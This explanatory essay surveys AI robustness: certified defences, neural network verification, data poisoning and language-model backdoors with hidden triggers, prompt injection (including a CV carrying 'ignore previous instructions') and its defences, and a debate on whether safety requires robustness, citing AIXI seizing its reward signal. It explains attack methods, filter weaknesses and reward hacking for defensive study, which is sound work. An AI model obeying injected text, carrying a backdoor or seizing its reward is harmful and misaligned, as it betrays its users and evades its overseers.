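Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each number can move by 0.64 / √150,528, which is about 0.0017, or 0.42 of a brightness level. An attacker who changes only one number can move it by 163 levels. The guarantee covers both changes and every other change of the same total length.

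It doesn't cover the attacks in the ImageNet tests above. Changing each of the 150,528 numbers by 4 levels gives a straight-line distance of about 6.1, more than nine times R. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the side can also exceed R, although a person would see the same picture.

The program has to estimate pA from a limited number of noisy copies, which limits the radius further. Even if all of 100,000 copies give the same answer, the program can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that pA is at least 0.99993. At σ = 0.5 this gives a radius of about 1.9, or 1.25 levels per number if the change is spread evenly. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and each image takes a great deal of computing.

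More noise increases the radius but makes images harder to recognise. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier that was right 67% of the time without an attack. At a radius of 3, they could guarantee correct answers for only 12%, and accuracy without an attack fell to 44%. Later methods have improved on these figures.

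Randomised smoothing works with a classifier of any size because the proof does not depend on how the classifier works. But it guarantees only that the answer stays the same near a particular image. If the hotel's model misreads a 7 as a 1, the guarantee applies to the wrong answer. Researchers could count correct answers for the 49% figure because they already knew the right labels for the test images, but the hotel does not know the right date on a new form.

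### Proofs about the network itself

Verifiers for neural networks analyse a model's internal numbers, much as verifiers for ordinary software analyse code. They calculate the range of values that each part of the network can produce from a given set of inputs.

Here is a very small network with one input x between −1 and 1:

```
a = the larger of 0 and x
b = the larger of 0 and -x
output = a + b
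```

Suppose the verifier has to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, which only shows that the output lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide because a and b are never positive at the same time. The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem at x = 0. For positive x, b is 0 and the output is at most 1. For negative x, a is 0 and the output is again at most 1, which completes the proof. The best current tools combine a more precise version of this range calculation with splitting. However, each extra split can double the number of cases, so 50 splits could lead to about 10^15 cases.

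*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how such tools performed in an annual competition, including on image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. One CIFAR-10 network classified 83.54% of images correctly. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved that 66.04% of images would keep their correct label under any change of up to 2 levels per number. For another 6.58%, it reached no answer within the limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A wider version of the network was slightly more accurate, but proofs succeeded for only 60.28% of images and time ran out for 14.33%.

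A network trained for changes of up to 8 levels had a proven accuracy of 35.49% at that limit. This is less than half the 75.28% that the best model, a different network, scores under attack, though a stronger attack could lower that score. Training a network so that verification succeeds also lowers its ordinary accuracy, to 57.19% for the first network.

Some networks in the competition are large, including an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but others had to be kept small to be manageable. The competition's two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, while large language models have many billions.

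One set of tasks uses small text classifiers that could serve as filters for larger language systems. Another program first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which the classifier treats as a point. Researchers reword a sentence in many ways, draw the smallest box around the resulting points and use the verifier to try to prove that the classifier gives the same label everywhere in the box. A new rewording may fall outside the box, so the proof isn't guaranteed to cover every sentence with that meaning.

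Verification comes closest to covering any input when the model is a small controller. Ladner and colleagues include nine control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the state of a system, such as its position and speed. A small network marks some states as safe. The verifier must prove that every marked state respects the safety limits and that the controller never moves the system from a marked state to an unmarked one. It checks this for all states within fixed bounds, not just those near a few examples. This is possible because there are few inputs and somebody could write down what "safe" means. The proof still relies on equations or another network to predict how the system moves, and these may be wrong.

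Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the necessary counterexample. The winner had one such result, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and an unfinished tool had 955. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. The organisers had to make special rules for cases so close that rounding could decide the answer. In the longer term, they want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

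### Training data as an input

A learned model's training data is also an input, and it arrives before anyone uses the model. If the hotel trains its digit reader on guests' forms, any guest can add a training example. In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples that make the finished model misbehave. This resembles the hidden state in PHP, because checking today's scan can't undo the effect of last year's training data.

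Data sanitisation is an attempt to remove poisoned examples before training, usually by discarding outliers, which are examples that differ too much from others with the same label. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, study two such rules. The first discards examples too far from the centre of their class. The second does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class centres.

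They also calculate roughly how much damage any attack can do if it has to get past the filter. Suppose the attacker adds s poisoned examples for every clean one. For certain simple models, the loss on clean data can't exceed

min over all models of (average loss on clean data + s × largest loss on any example the filter accepts)

Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned examples together. For any given model, an attacker can raise this total most by adding copies of whichever example that passes the filter has the largest loss under that model. The resulting total is an upper bound on the trained model's total loss, and therefore on its loss on the clean data, which is part of that total. The guarantee assumes that loss on new data is close to loss on the clean training data, and that the filter doesn't discard clean examples that matter.

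The results depend heavily on the task. For telling handwritten 1s from 7s, Steinhardt and colleagues could guarantee an error rate of at most 7%, even when poisoned examples amounted to 30% of the number of clean ones, but only with a filter that knew the true centres of the two classes. No real filter knows these. When the filter had to calculate the centres from data that included the poison, an attack of the same size moved them and raised the error rate to 40%. The guarantee then held only for up to 5% poison. For a model that judges whether film reviews are positive, just 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%, even when the filter knew the true centres.

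Outlier filters also assume that poisoned examples look unusual. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) showed that an attacker can coordinate poisoned examples so that each one looks normal. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks got past five common filters and raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%. In a CIFAR-10 experiment from *Witches' Brew* (2020), an outlier filter removed 500 images, of which 248 were poisoned, compared with about 200 if the 500 had been chosen at random.

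### A near-constant number of documents

Companies train language models on text from the public web, which anyone can write. Larger models once seemed safer because they train on more text, and an attacker was thought to need to poison a fixed percentage of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents designed to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here, a trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish.

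About 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested, while 100 were not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

A filter that catches a high percentage of poisoned documents mainly increases the number an attacker must plant. If it removes 99%, the attacker needs about 25,000 documents instead of 250, which may still be feasible on the web. Attacks may be harder in practice than in these experiments. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones may need more examples. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

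### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a small language model to answer only in German and then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. Another copy was trained on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones, which the original model had written for other users. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

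Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone leave two possibilities open. The German habit could belong to the task of continuing number lists or to the name Michael, and training attributes it mostly to the task. The clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves the name. A simple formula captures this. Let P be the number of poisoned examples, C the number of clean ones and q how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The share of the habit that the model picks up is

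1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the name. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76% after adding 100,000 clean ones. The values of a and c were chosen for illustration, so the close match with 72% is not strong evidence for the formula. But the formula also fits other results. For example, replacing the clean lists with general instructions (q near 0) removed the effect entirely.

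Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in an image classifier and in models trained on examples of a model cheating on tasks. After training on only the cheating examples, a model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when its instructions included the trigger, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate was 15.7%. Nearly all the experiments used small models and a form of training that changes only part of the model, so the effect may differ in large models.

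If the effect is general, a filter that checks training examples one at a time cannot be fully reliable, because an example that is harmless in one collection may be harmful in another. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2026) also showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

One possible remedy is a form of canonicalisation. Before mixing data from several sources, developers could remove or standardise features that reveal where each example came from, such as names, templates and tags. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the number lists, the models no longer answered in German in any of the nine versions tested. But the researchers knew that the name was the trigger, and they have not tested the remedy on data with an unknown trigger.

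## Can a language model be made to treat untrusted text only as data?

Developers can inspect a language model's training data before anyone uses the model, but once in use it also receives e-mails, web pages and documents from strangers, any of which may contain instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C that Britain's NCSC published in December 2025, gives the example of a program for recruiters that tells a model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, then adds the candidate's CV. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model follows this line, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

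This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text that it should have treated only as data. The name dates from 2022 and alludes to SQL injection. The CV is an indirect case because the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and only writes text that the system later processes. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) also mentions accidental cases, where there is no attacker and a model acts on instructions that someone wrote for human readers.

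The damage depends on what the model can do. A model that only scores CVs can give a wrong score, but an agent (a model that can use tools such as an e-mail account) may act on the injected text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an e-mail containing a hidden request for the last month of internal messages. An attacker can send the same e-mail to a thousand inboxes without picking a victim, and it can work on any agent that summarises one of those inboxes.

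### The NCSC's argument

A parameterised query is safe because the database works out the structure of the command before the value arrives. A language model has no such stage. The program joins the instruction and the CV into one text and splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model calculates how likely each possible next token is, adds one to the text and repeats. Its answer therefore comes from

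P(next token | instruction + CV + answer so far)

and nothing in this calculation settles what the task is before the CV comes in. David C concludes that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection. Training a model to prefer its instructions, or highlighting which text is data, only lays the distinction over a technology that doesn't have it.

David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". On this view, developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model. OpenAI took a similar position the same month, admitting that prompt injection may never be fully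 solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

A model could still learn to treat untrusted text only as data, even though nothing in it enforces that boundary. It produces text by predicting the next token, and the most likely token could always be the one a perfectly careful assistant would write. But there is no reason to be sure that this holds for every CV.

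The goal is also harder to define for a language model than for SQL. A guest's surname should never affect the structure of a database command, but a document has to affect what the model writes, or the model couldn't summarise it. Sometimes the user even wants the model to act on a request in untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes an e-mail assistant whose user asks it to reply with the information the sender is requesting. The assistant has to carry out one request from the e-mail and ignore any others. Which one it should carry out depends on what the user meant, and nobody has a specification for that.

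### Marking the untrusted text

The simplest attempt at separation is to tell the model which text is untrusted. Hines and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, call their methods for this spotlighting. The program changes the untrusted text in a recognisable way, and the instructions explain the change and forbid the model to follow anything in text that looks like that. Here are three versions of a hotel review:

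```
delimiting:   << The room was clean and quiet. >>
datamarking:  The^room^was^clean^and^quiet.
encoding:     Gur ebbz jnf pyrna naq dhvrg.
```

Delimiting marks the beginning and end of the untrusted text, and datamarking replaces every space in it with a symbol. The third version here moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and capable models can read the result without help.

Hines and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 documents, each with an injected instruction to reply with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, the attack worked on about 60% of the documents in one test. Adding a warning to the instructions made almost no difference, while delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking cut it to 3.1% for summarising the document and 8% for answering questions about it, and encoding cut it to 0% and 1.8% respectively. But GPT-3.5 often misread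 encoded text and did its ordinary tasks much worse, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for more capable models.

Delimiters have the same weakness as quotation marks in SQL, since an attacker who knows the closing symbol can type it. Ordinary input sanitisation helps here, because the program can choose a marker from the characters Unicode reserves for private use and delete that character from all incoming text. This reliably stops an attacker from forging the marker, since there is only one character to look for. However, the model can still follow an instruction that has the marker on every word.

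Spotlighting's inventors meant it to label where text came from, but it may work mainly for a different reason. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version for Google's Gemini that inserts a marker after every eight characters of an e-mail. Experiments showed that this helps mainly by breaking the attack's key phrases into unusual tokens, which makes the model less likely to react to them. According to the paper, the defence will probably do badly against attacks in some languages.

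The rates from 2024 also come from variations on one simple attack. They measure how well spotlighting stops that attack on old models, but give little evidence of how well it would stop a new attack written by someone who knows about the markers.

### Training the separation

In 2024 Sizhe Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed structured queries, which, unlike spotlighting, also change the model. The program sends the instruction and the data in two parts, each with a reserved marker in front, and deletes any copies of these markers from incoming text. The researchers trained models on examples in which the data part contained an instruction and the right answer ignored it. After this training, simple hand-written attacks almost never worked, but the strongest attack, whose wording a computer had optimised against the model, still succeeded more than half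 the time.

The same group later trained models to prefer answers to the real instruction over answers to the injected one. This reduced the success rate of optimised attacks to below 15%.

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which Eric Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above text from web pages and other tools. Training teaches the model to follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with the higher ones. Wallace and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 became up to 63% more robust, with a gain of over 30% against one type of attack that the training had left out.

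Other researchers change how the model represents the text. Each token enters a model as a list of numbers, and the word "approve" normally has the same list in the recruiter's instruction as in the CV. Tong Wu and colleagues (2024) added a second list that records whether the token came from the developer, the user or a document. On two benchmarks, average accuracy under attack rose by up to 16% and 19%. In 2025 Egor Zverev and colleagues rotated the numbers of every data token by 90 degrees, so that "approve" starts out as a different list in a CV than in an instruction. They found that this improved the separation of instructions from data, even without training on attacks.

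These designs come closest to a typed value such as the hotel's `Date`, because an outsider can't change the label. But nothing enforces the label, because the network's later layers mix the numbers from all the tokens, and only training determines how much the label affects the result. So although each token's origin is certain, the model's response to it is still probabilistic. David C's argument about guarantees therefore still holds for all of these attempts.

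### Screening inputs, and the figures for 2026

A classifier can also screen text before the model acts on it. David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. A trained classifier can catch some new wordings but misses others. Many published defences have failed adaptive testing, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence.

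Anthropic publishes unusually detailed results with and without its classifiers. Its input classifiers, which it calls probes, inspect whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or a file, before the model acts on it. In auto mode, a second classifier examines the actions the model is about to take and blocks dangerous ones. The table shows the September 2026 results for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Test | Successful attempts without probes | With probes | Scenarios with at least one success, without probes | With probes |
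|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing (last column and "with probes" in auto mode) | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The first three tests used Shade, an attack program from the security company Gray Swan that improves with practice, and gave it 200 attempts at each scenario. The browsing test used attacks that people had developed against an older Claude model, with ten attempts at each scenario.

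The second row shows that a lower average success rate may do little to stop a persistent attacker. The probes stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would have succeeded, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded fell only from 38 to 36. If only 1% of attempts work, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, because real attackers rarely know the exact system they are attacking and risk discovery each time they try. That is a fair point about a company's private agent, but it applies less to a popular product that attackers can buy and practise on.

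The same row also shows that a safeguard against one danger made another worse. A different classifier detects requests that might help with hacking and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It passed on about 64% of the requests in this test, and roughly 89% of those led to successful attacks. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself did. That result is impressive, but it probably overstates Fable 5.1's resistance. The hacking classifier determined which requests the model answered, so these may have been the weaker attacks, and Shade had been trained against earlier models.

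Comparisons between developers rely on a fixed collection of attacks. Gray Swan's benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen from public competitions because they worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeds 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, which has the lowest rate among other developers' models, and between 24% and 53% against most other models. Gray Swan tested the other developers' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

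These percentages depend heavily on the version of the benchmark. In July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reported an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, the reported results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%. For attacks on Opus 5 in the browser, The Decoder reported a success rate of 0% across 129 scenarios in July, but in September new attacks succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios with the safeguards off and in none in auto mode. Zero successes in 110 scenarios is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios.

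Models have still become much more robust. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was operating a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In the September test, which may not have been identical, only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1. Classifiers have improved too. In earlier browser tests, Anthropic found that its old safeguards lowered the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks after Fable 5.1, reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test.

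### A limit on fast filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no filter much faster than the model can catch everything the model misses.

Their theorem involves a source of innocent prompts, G, which can produce many different ones. It says that for any such G there is a model M′ and a source of adversarial prompts, G′, with these properties:

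- G′ takes about as long to produce a prompt as G.
- Prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output.
- No filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can distinguish prompts from G′ from prompts from G.

Such a filter has to let harmful prompts through or reject innocent ones. The theorem covers filters that can learn from the model's answers to test prompts but don't have full access to the model's internal workings when in use.

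The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to create but can't be solved without a certain amount of computation, done one step after another. Cryptographers have a well-known candidate but, as is normal in their field, no proof that it is secure. The filter fails here because it has less time than the model, whereas the limit in Rice's theorem applies no matter how much time is available.

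The theorem proves that a model with this weakness exists, but not that today's models have it. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but argue that flaws which looked artificial have led to real attacks before, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a contract on Ethereum, a system for digital money. That is a reason to distrust anyone who promises a perfect filter, but it isn't evidence about ordinary attacks. The line in the candidate's CV, for example, is plain English, and a small classifier may well catch it.

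The main theorem also doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues doubt that such a filter would be useful, because it could replace the model and someone would have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. This objection is less convincing for prompt injection. A second copy of the same model, without access to tools or private data, could read each e-mail first and only flag suspicious text. The theorem doesn't rule this out, though it would make the system considerably more expensive to run, and an attack that works on one copy might work on both.

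The result also extends to filters that rewrite a prompt and pass it on, the counterpart of encoding or canonicalisation. This version relies on a way of hiding a watermark in text so that the watermark survives the kinds of edits the filter makes. Another version covers filters that check the model's output, even if they have more computing time than the model, but only where harm is very hard to recognise.

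### CaMeL, step by step

A defence that doesn't have to recognise attacks avoids these limits. Developers can assume that the model will sometimes follow injected text and restrict what can happen when it does, which is containment applied to a language model. David C recommends putting most of the effort into safeguards of this kind, written in ordinary code, and passes on a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a stranger's e-mail, the model could do only what the hotel would let that stranger do.

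CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, applies this idea in more detail. Suppose a clerk at the hotel types: "Send Ms O'Brien her invoice, at the address in her latest e-mail." CaMeL gives this request to a first model, which can plan but never receives the e-mail. It writes a short program:

```
mail    = latest_email(from = "O'Brien")
address = ask_reader("Which address should the invoice go to?", mail)
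invoice = get_invoice("O'Brien")
send_email(to = address, attachment = invoice)
```

An interpreter written in ordinary code then runs the program line by line. The first line fetches the e-mail. The second passes it to another model, the reader, which has no tools and can only return an answer of the required kind, here an e-mail address. The interpreter stores the answer under the name `address`, and the planning model works only with that name. Willison had proposed this division between two models in 2023.

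Suppose the e-mail contains a hidden request for the full guest list. The request may completely control the reader's output, but the program has no line that fetches the guest list, and the reader can't add one. As with a parameterised query, the structure was complete before the untrusted value arrived. The kind of separation used in databases is therefore possible in the code around the model, but not inside the model.

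The attacker can still influence the value. The hidden text might cause the reader to return the attacker's address, and the fourth line would then send the invoice there. To prevent this, the interpreter records where each value came from and who may receive it, much like taint tracking. It checks these records before it sends anything. Here, the address came from an outside e-mail, and only Ms O'Brien and the hotel's staff may receive the invoice. If the address isn't one that the hotel already has for her, the interpreter stops and asks the clerk. The check doesn't use a language model, so the wording of the e-mail can't change it.

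On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. It needed nearly three times as many tokens, which roughly determine the cost of using a model. These figures come from 2025 models, and newer ones may write better plans. Someone also has to write the rules about who may receive what. A hotel could probably manage this for invoices and guest lists, but writing rules for everything in a large company's files would take a lot of work. If the rules are too strict, the clerk will have to confirm many harmless e-mails.

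### Six designs for agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that an agent for arbitrary tasks can offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models. They ask what useful but more limited agents developers can build instead. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs and apply them to ten example systems. CaMeL is an instance of the fifth design.

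| Design | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Text in the results has no effect on the model |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of those actions, such as the body of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for its own document |
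| Two models | One model has tools, and another without tools reads the untrusted text | Falsify the text that the second model produces |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which runs on the untrusted text | Change values that the program uses |
| Minimal context | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, but not the wording of the reply |

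The last design is for cases where the user is the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database search. The system then removes the customer's message, so the model writes its reply from the search results alone.

Fixing an assistant's actions in advance gives less protection when those actions are powerful. In one example, an assistant tidying a user's files commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Injected text could still get it to find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. CaMeL's permission check is meant to prevent this kind of attack.

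Restricting the answers a model can give is often more effective. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among a thousand files and send them to the accounts department. If a separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no, an attacker can at most get a malicious file sent to accounts, which they could also do by submitting a real invoice. A yes or no carries one bit of information, and a date or room number not much more, so ordinary code can check the answer completely. This is the same approach as King's `parseDate`, except that a language model reads the input. A free-text summary offers no such protection, because any harmful message could also be part of a legitimate summary.

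These designs reduce what agents can do. For instance, an agent that answers questions from a database can't decide from its first results that it needs another search. The designs also don't suit tasks whose steps depend on the untrusted text, such as dealing with whatever a guest asks for in an e-mail.

### What an injection can still do

None of the designs that let a model process the untrusted text can keep out false content when the output is text for a person to read. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, a user asks an assistant to e-mail the day's schedule to their boss. An attacker who has put an injection in a calendar entry can't change the recipient or send another e-mail, but can rewrite the schedule. The boss then receives an e-mail from a trusted colleague containing whatever the attacker wanted, perhaps a request to approve a payment. The e-mail could also carry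 a new injection for the boss's assistant.

Confidential information can leak in the same way. If an assistant drafts a reply to an attacker, injected text may get it to include private details in invisible characters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even a vigilant user who reads every e-mail before sending it could miss them. Conventional sanitisation helps here, since a program can remove invisible characters with a simple allowlist, but no such rule exists for private details written in ordinary words. Asking the user to confirm each action is also unreliable, because people who get too many requests grow tired and approve unsafe ones.

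Some attacks only change which option an agent chooses. A booking agent has to read descriptions written by hotels, and one of these might include an instruction to always book that hotel, or to book the expensive suite when the user asked for a simple room. Ordinary code can enforce a maximum price and the right type of room, but it can't determine which of the remaining hotels the user would like best, so an injection can still steer the agent towards one of them.

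The recruiter's case shows this problem most clearly, because the score is the only thing the candidate wants to change. If a separate model scores each CV, the hidden line can't lower other candidates' scores, and removing text that a human reader couldn't see would remove the line itself. But a candidate could still write the instruction in visible text, or invent a degree instead. The invented degree isn't an injection, so a model that treated the CV purely as data would also give it a high score unless somebody checked with the university.

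## Does a safe AI system have to behave well on every input?

No known defence makes a language model behave well on every input. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about whether safety requires this. Some want AI to meet the standard of computer security, where a single bad input shows that a design is broken. Others think learned models can't meet this standard and don't need to. The dispute is mainly about future systems more capable than people, which could do far more damage than a chatbot.

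### The case for the security standard

A bridge builder has to find a design that stays up, while a cryptographer has to find one that withstands every attack an opponent can think of. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AI safety mindset*, an article last updated in 2017, that the cryptographer's task is harder to achieve and harder to confirm, because a design that has survived every attack so far may still fail the next one.

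An AI system doesn't have to be an attacker to find flaws that ordinary use would miss. Yudkowsky expects a very capable system to search hard for whatever scores best by its own criterion, and such a search can find them. Suppose an agent rates possible plans with a learned model, and one plan in a million is harmful but gets an absurdly high score. Picking at random gives the agent a one-in-a-million chance of choosing such a plan. If it rates ten million random plans and takes the one with the highest score, the chance is about 99.995%.

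Yudkowsky's main example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises a reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that programmers would control the signal and use it to train the agent. Hutter's student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. AIXI would then be doing exactly what its formula specifies, so this would not be a malfunction.

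Yudkowsky therefore wants designers to fix a flaw even if the input that triggers it seems absurdly unlikely. If NASA's engineers found that a space probe's software would crash when seven planets lined up, they would fix it without asking whether that could happen during the mission. The flaw would show that they had misunderstood their own software, and other inputs might crash it too. By the same reasoning, an AI that would harm people if it were all-knowing and all-powerful has a faulty design, even if it never gains those powers. Yudkowsky calls checking for this flaw the Omni Test.

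Trusting one's own judgement about which flaws matter is also risky. Yudkowsky imagines a program that checks a 20-character password and answers only yes or no. Its maker has proved that it never accepts a wrong password. With 95 possible characters, there are about 4 × 10^39 possible passwords. But the program compares one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. An attacker who measures the delay can work out each character separately, using at most 95 × 20 = 1,900 different guesses, each repeated often enough to average out random delays.

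*Security Mindset*, a post by a security practitioner who has attacked and defended computer systems since 2000, reaches similar conclusions from experience. The practitioner tested one organisation's website every year and kept reporting the same cross-site scripting flaw, because the developers wrote ever more complicated filters for the latest attack instead of encoding the output correctly. The practitioner still recommends listing known failures, because the software industry needed many examples of this flaw before it understood the right fix. AI developers may not get many examples if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

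The practitioner found ways to make roughly 80% of web vulnerabilities impossible by design, often by taking dangerous functions away from programmers, but doubts that such restrictions would be acceptable in most AI research. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) also draws on cybersecurity to argue that developers should design models to be secure from the start.

*Security Mindset* goes too far in calling formal proofs of assurance "provably impossible", since EverParse's parsers have such proofs. The bigger obstacle for AI is the lack of a specification of good behaviour.

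### The case against it

Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), replies that safety can't require perfect robustness, because people don't have it. Extreme pain, starvation or exhaustion could make anyone act badly. Pope thinks safety depends on whether a person or an AI steers towards such situations or away from them. People take steps to avoid being tortured into betraying their principles, and an AI that knew its own weaknesses could likewise avoid inputs that exploit them. Pope expects that giving an AI a preference for avoiding such inputs will be far easier than making it immune to every attack.

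Pope's example was ChatGPT. Users could get it to break its rules with clever prompts, but it did not steer ordinary conversations towards such prompts.

Pope also doubts that intuitions from security apply to learned models, which tolerate changes that would ruin other machines. Rearranging the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense or a security hole, but researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, or join parts of different models without retraining. They can also train copies of a model on separate tasks, add up the resulting changes to the model's internal numbers, and get one model that is good at several of the tasks.

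These results count against the practitioner's claim that a system will have any failure its designers did not explicitly guard against. They are weaker evidence about bad inputs, because nobody chose the changes to do harm. Image classifiers also tolerate random noise, but they still fail when an attacker chooses an equally faint change.

Pope has a better argument about training. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers adapt and soon get past it nearly every time. But if a training method gives an AI good values 99% of the time, there is no attacker in the training process to find ways around it, so the method should work just as often on the next model.

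That seems right, but a 1% failure rate is high if each failure is catastrophic. If developers train 69 models this way and the failures are independent, there is an even chance that at least one model has bad values. The developers also have to measure the failure rate, and a model with bad values might pass their tests.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Yudkowsky and Pope both want the first line of defence to be an AI that has no wish to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky doesn't propose to outwit a hostile superintelligence, and Pope concedes that a sufficiently bad failure would create an intelligent adversary. They mainly disagree about how hard it is to avoid creating one.

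### Who chooses the inputs?

A failure rate measured under normal conditions is informative if inputs come only from the weather or ordinary customers, but not if attackers choose them. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues reported training an opponent to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Pope accepts that some users of a public chatbot will attack it in this way. For such a chatbot, the security standard describes the problem well.

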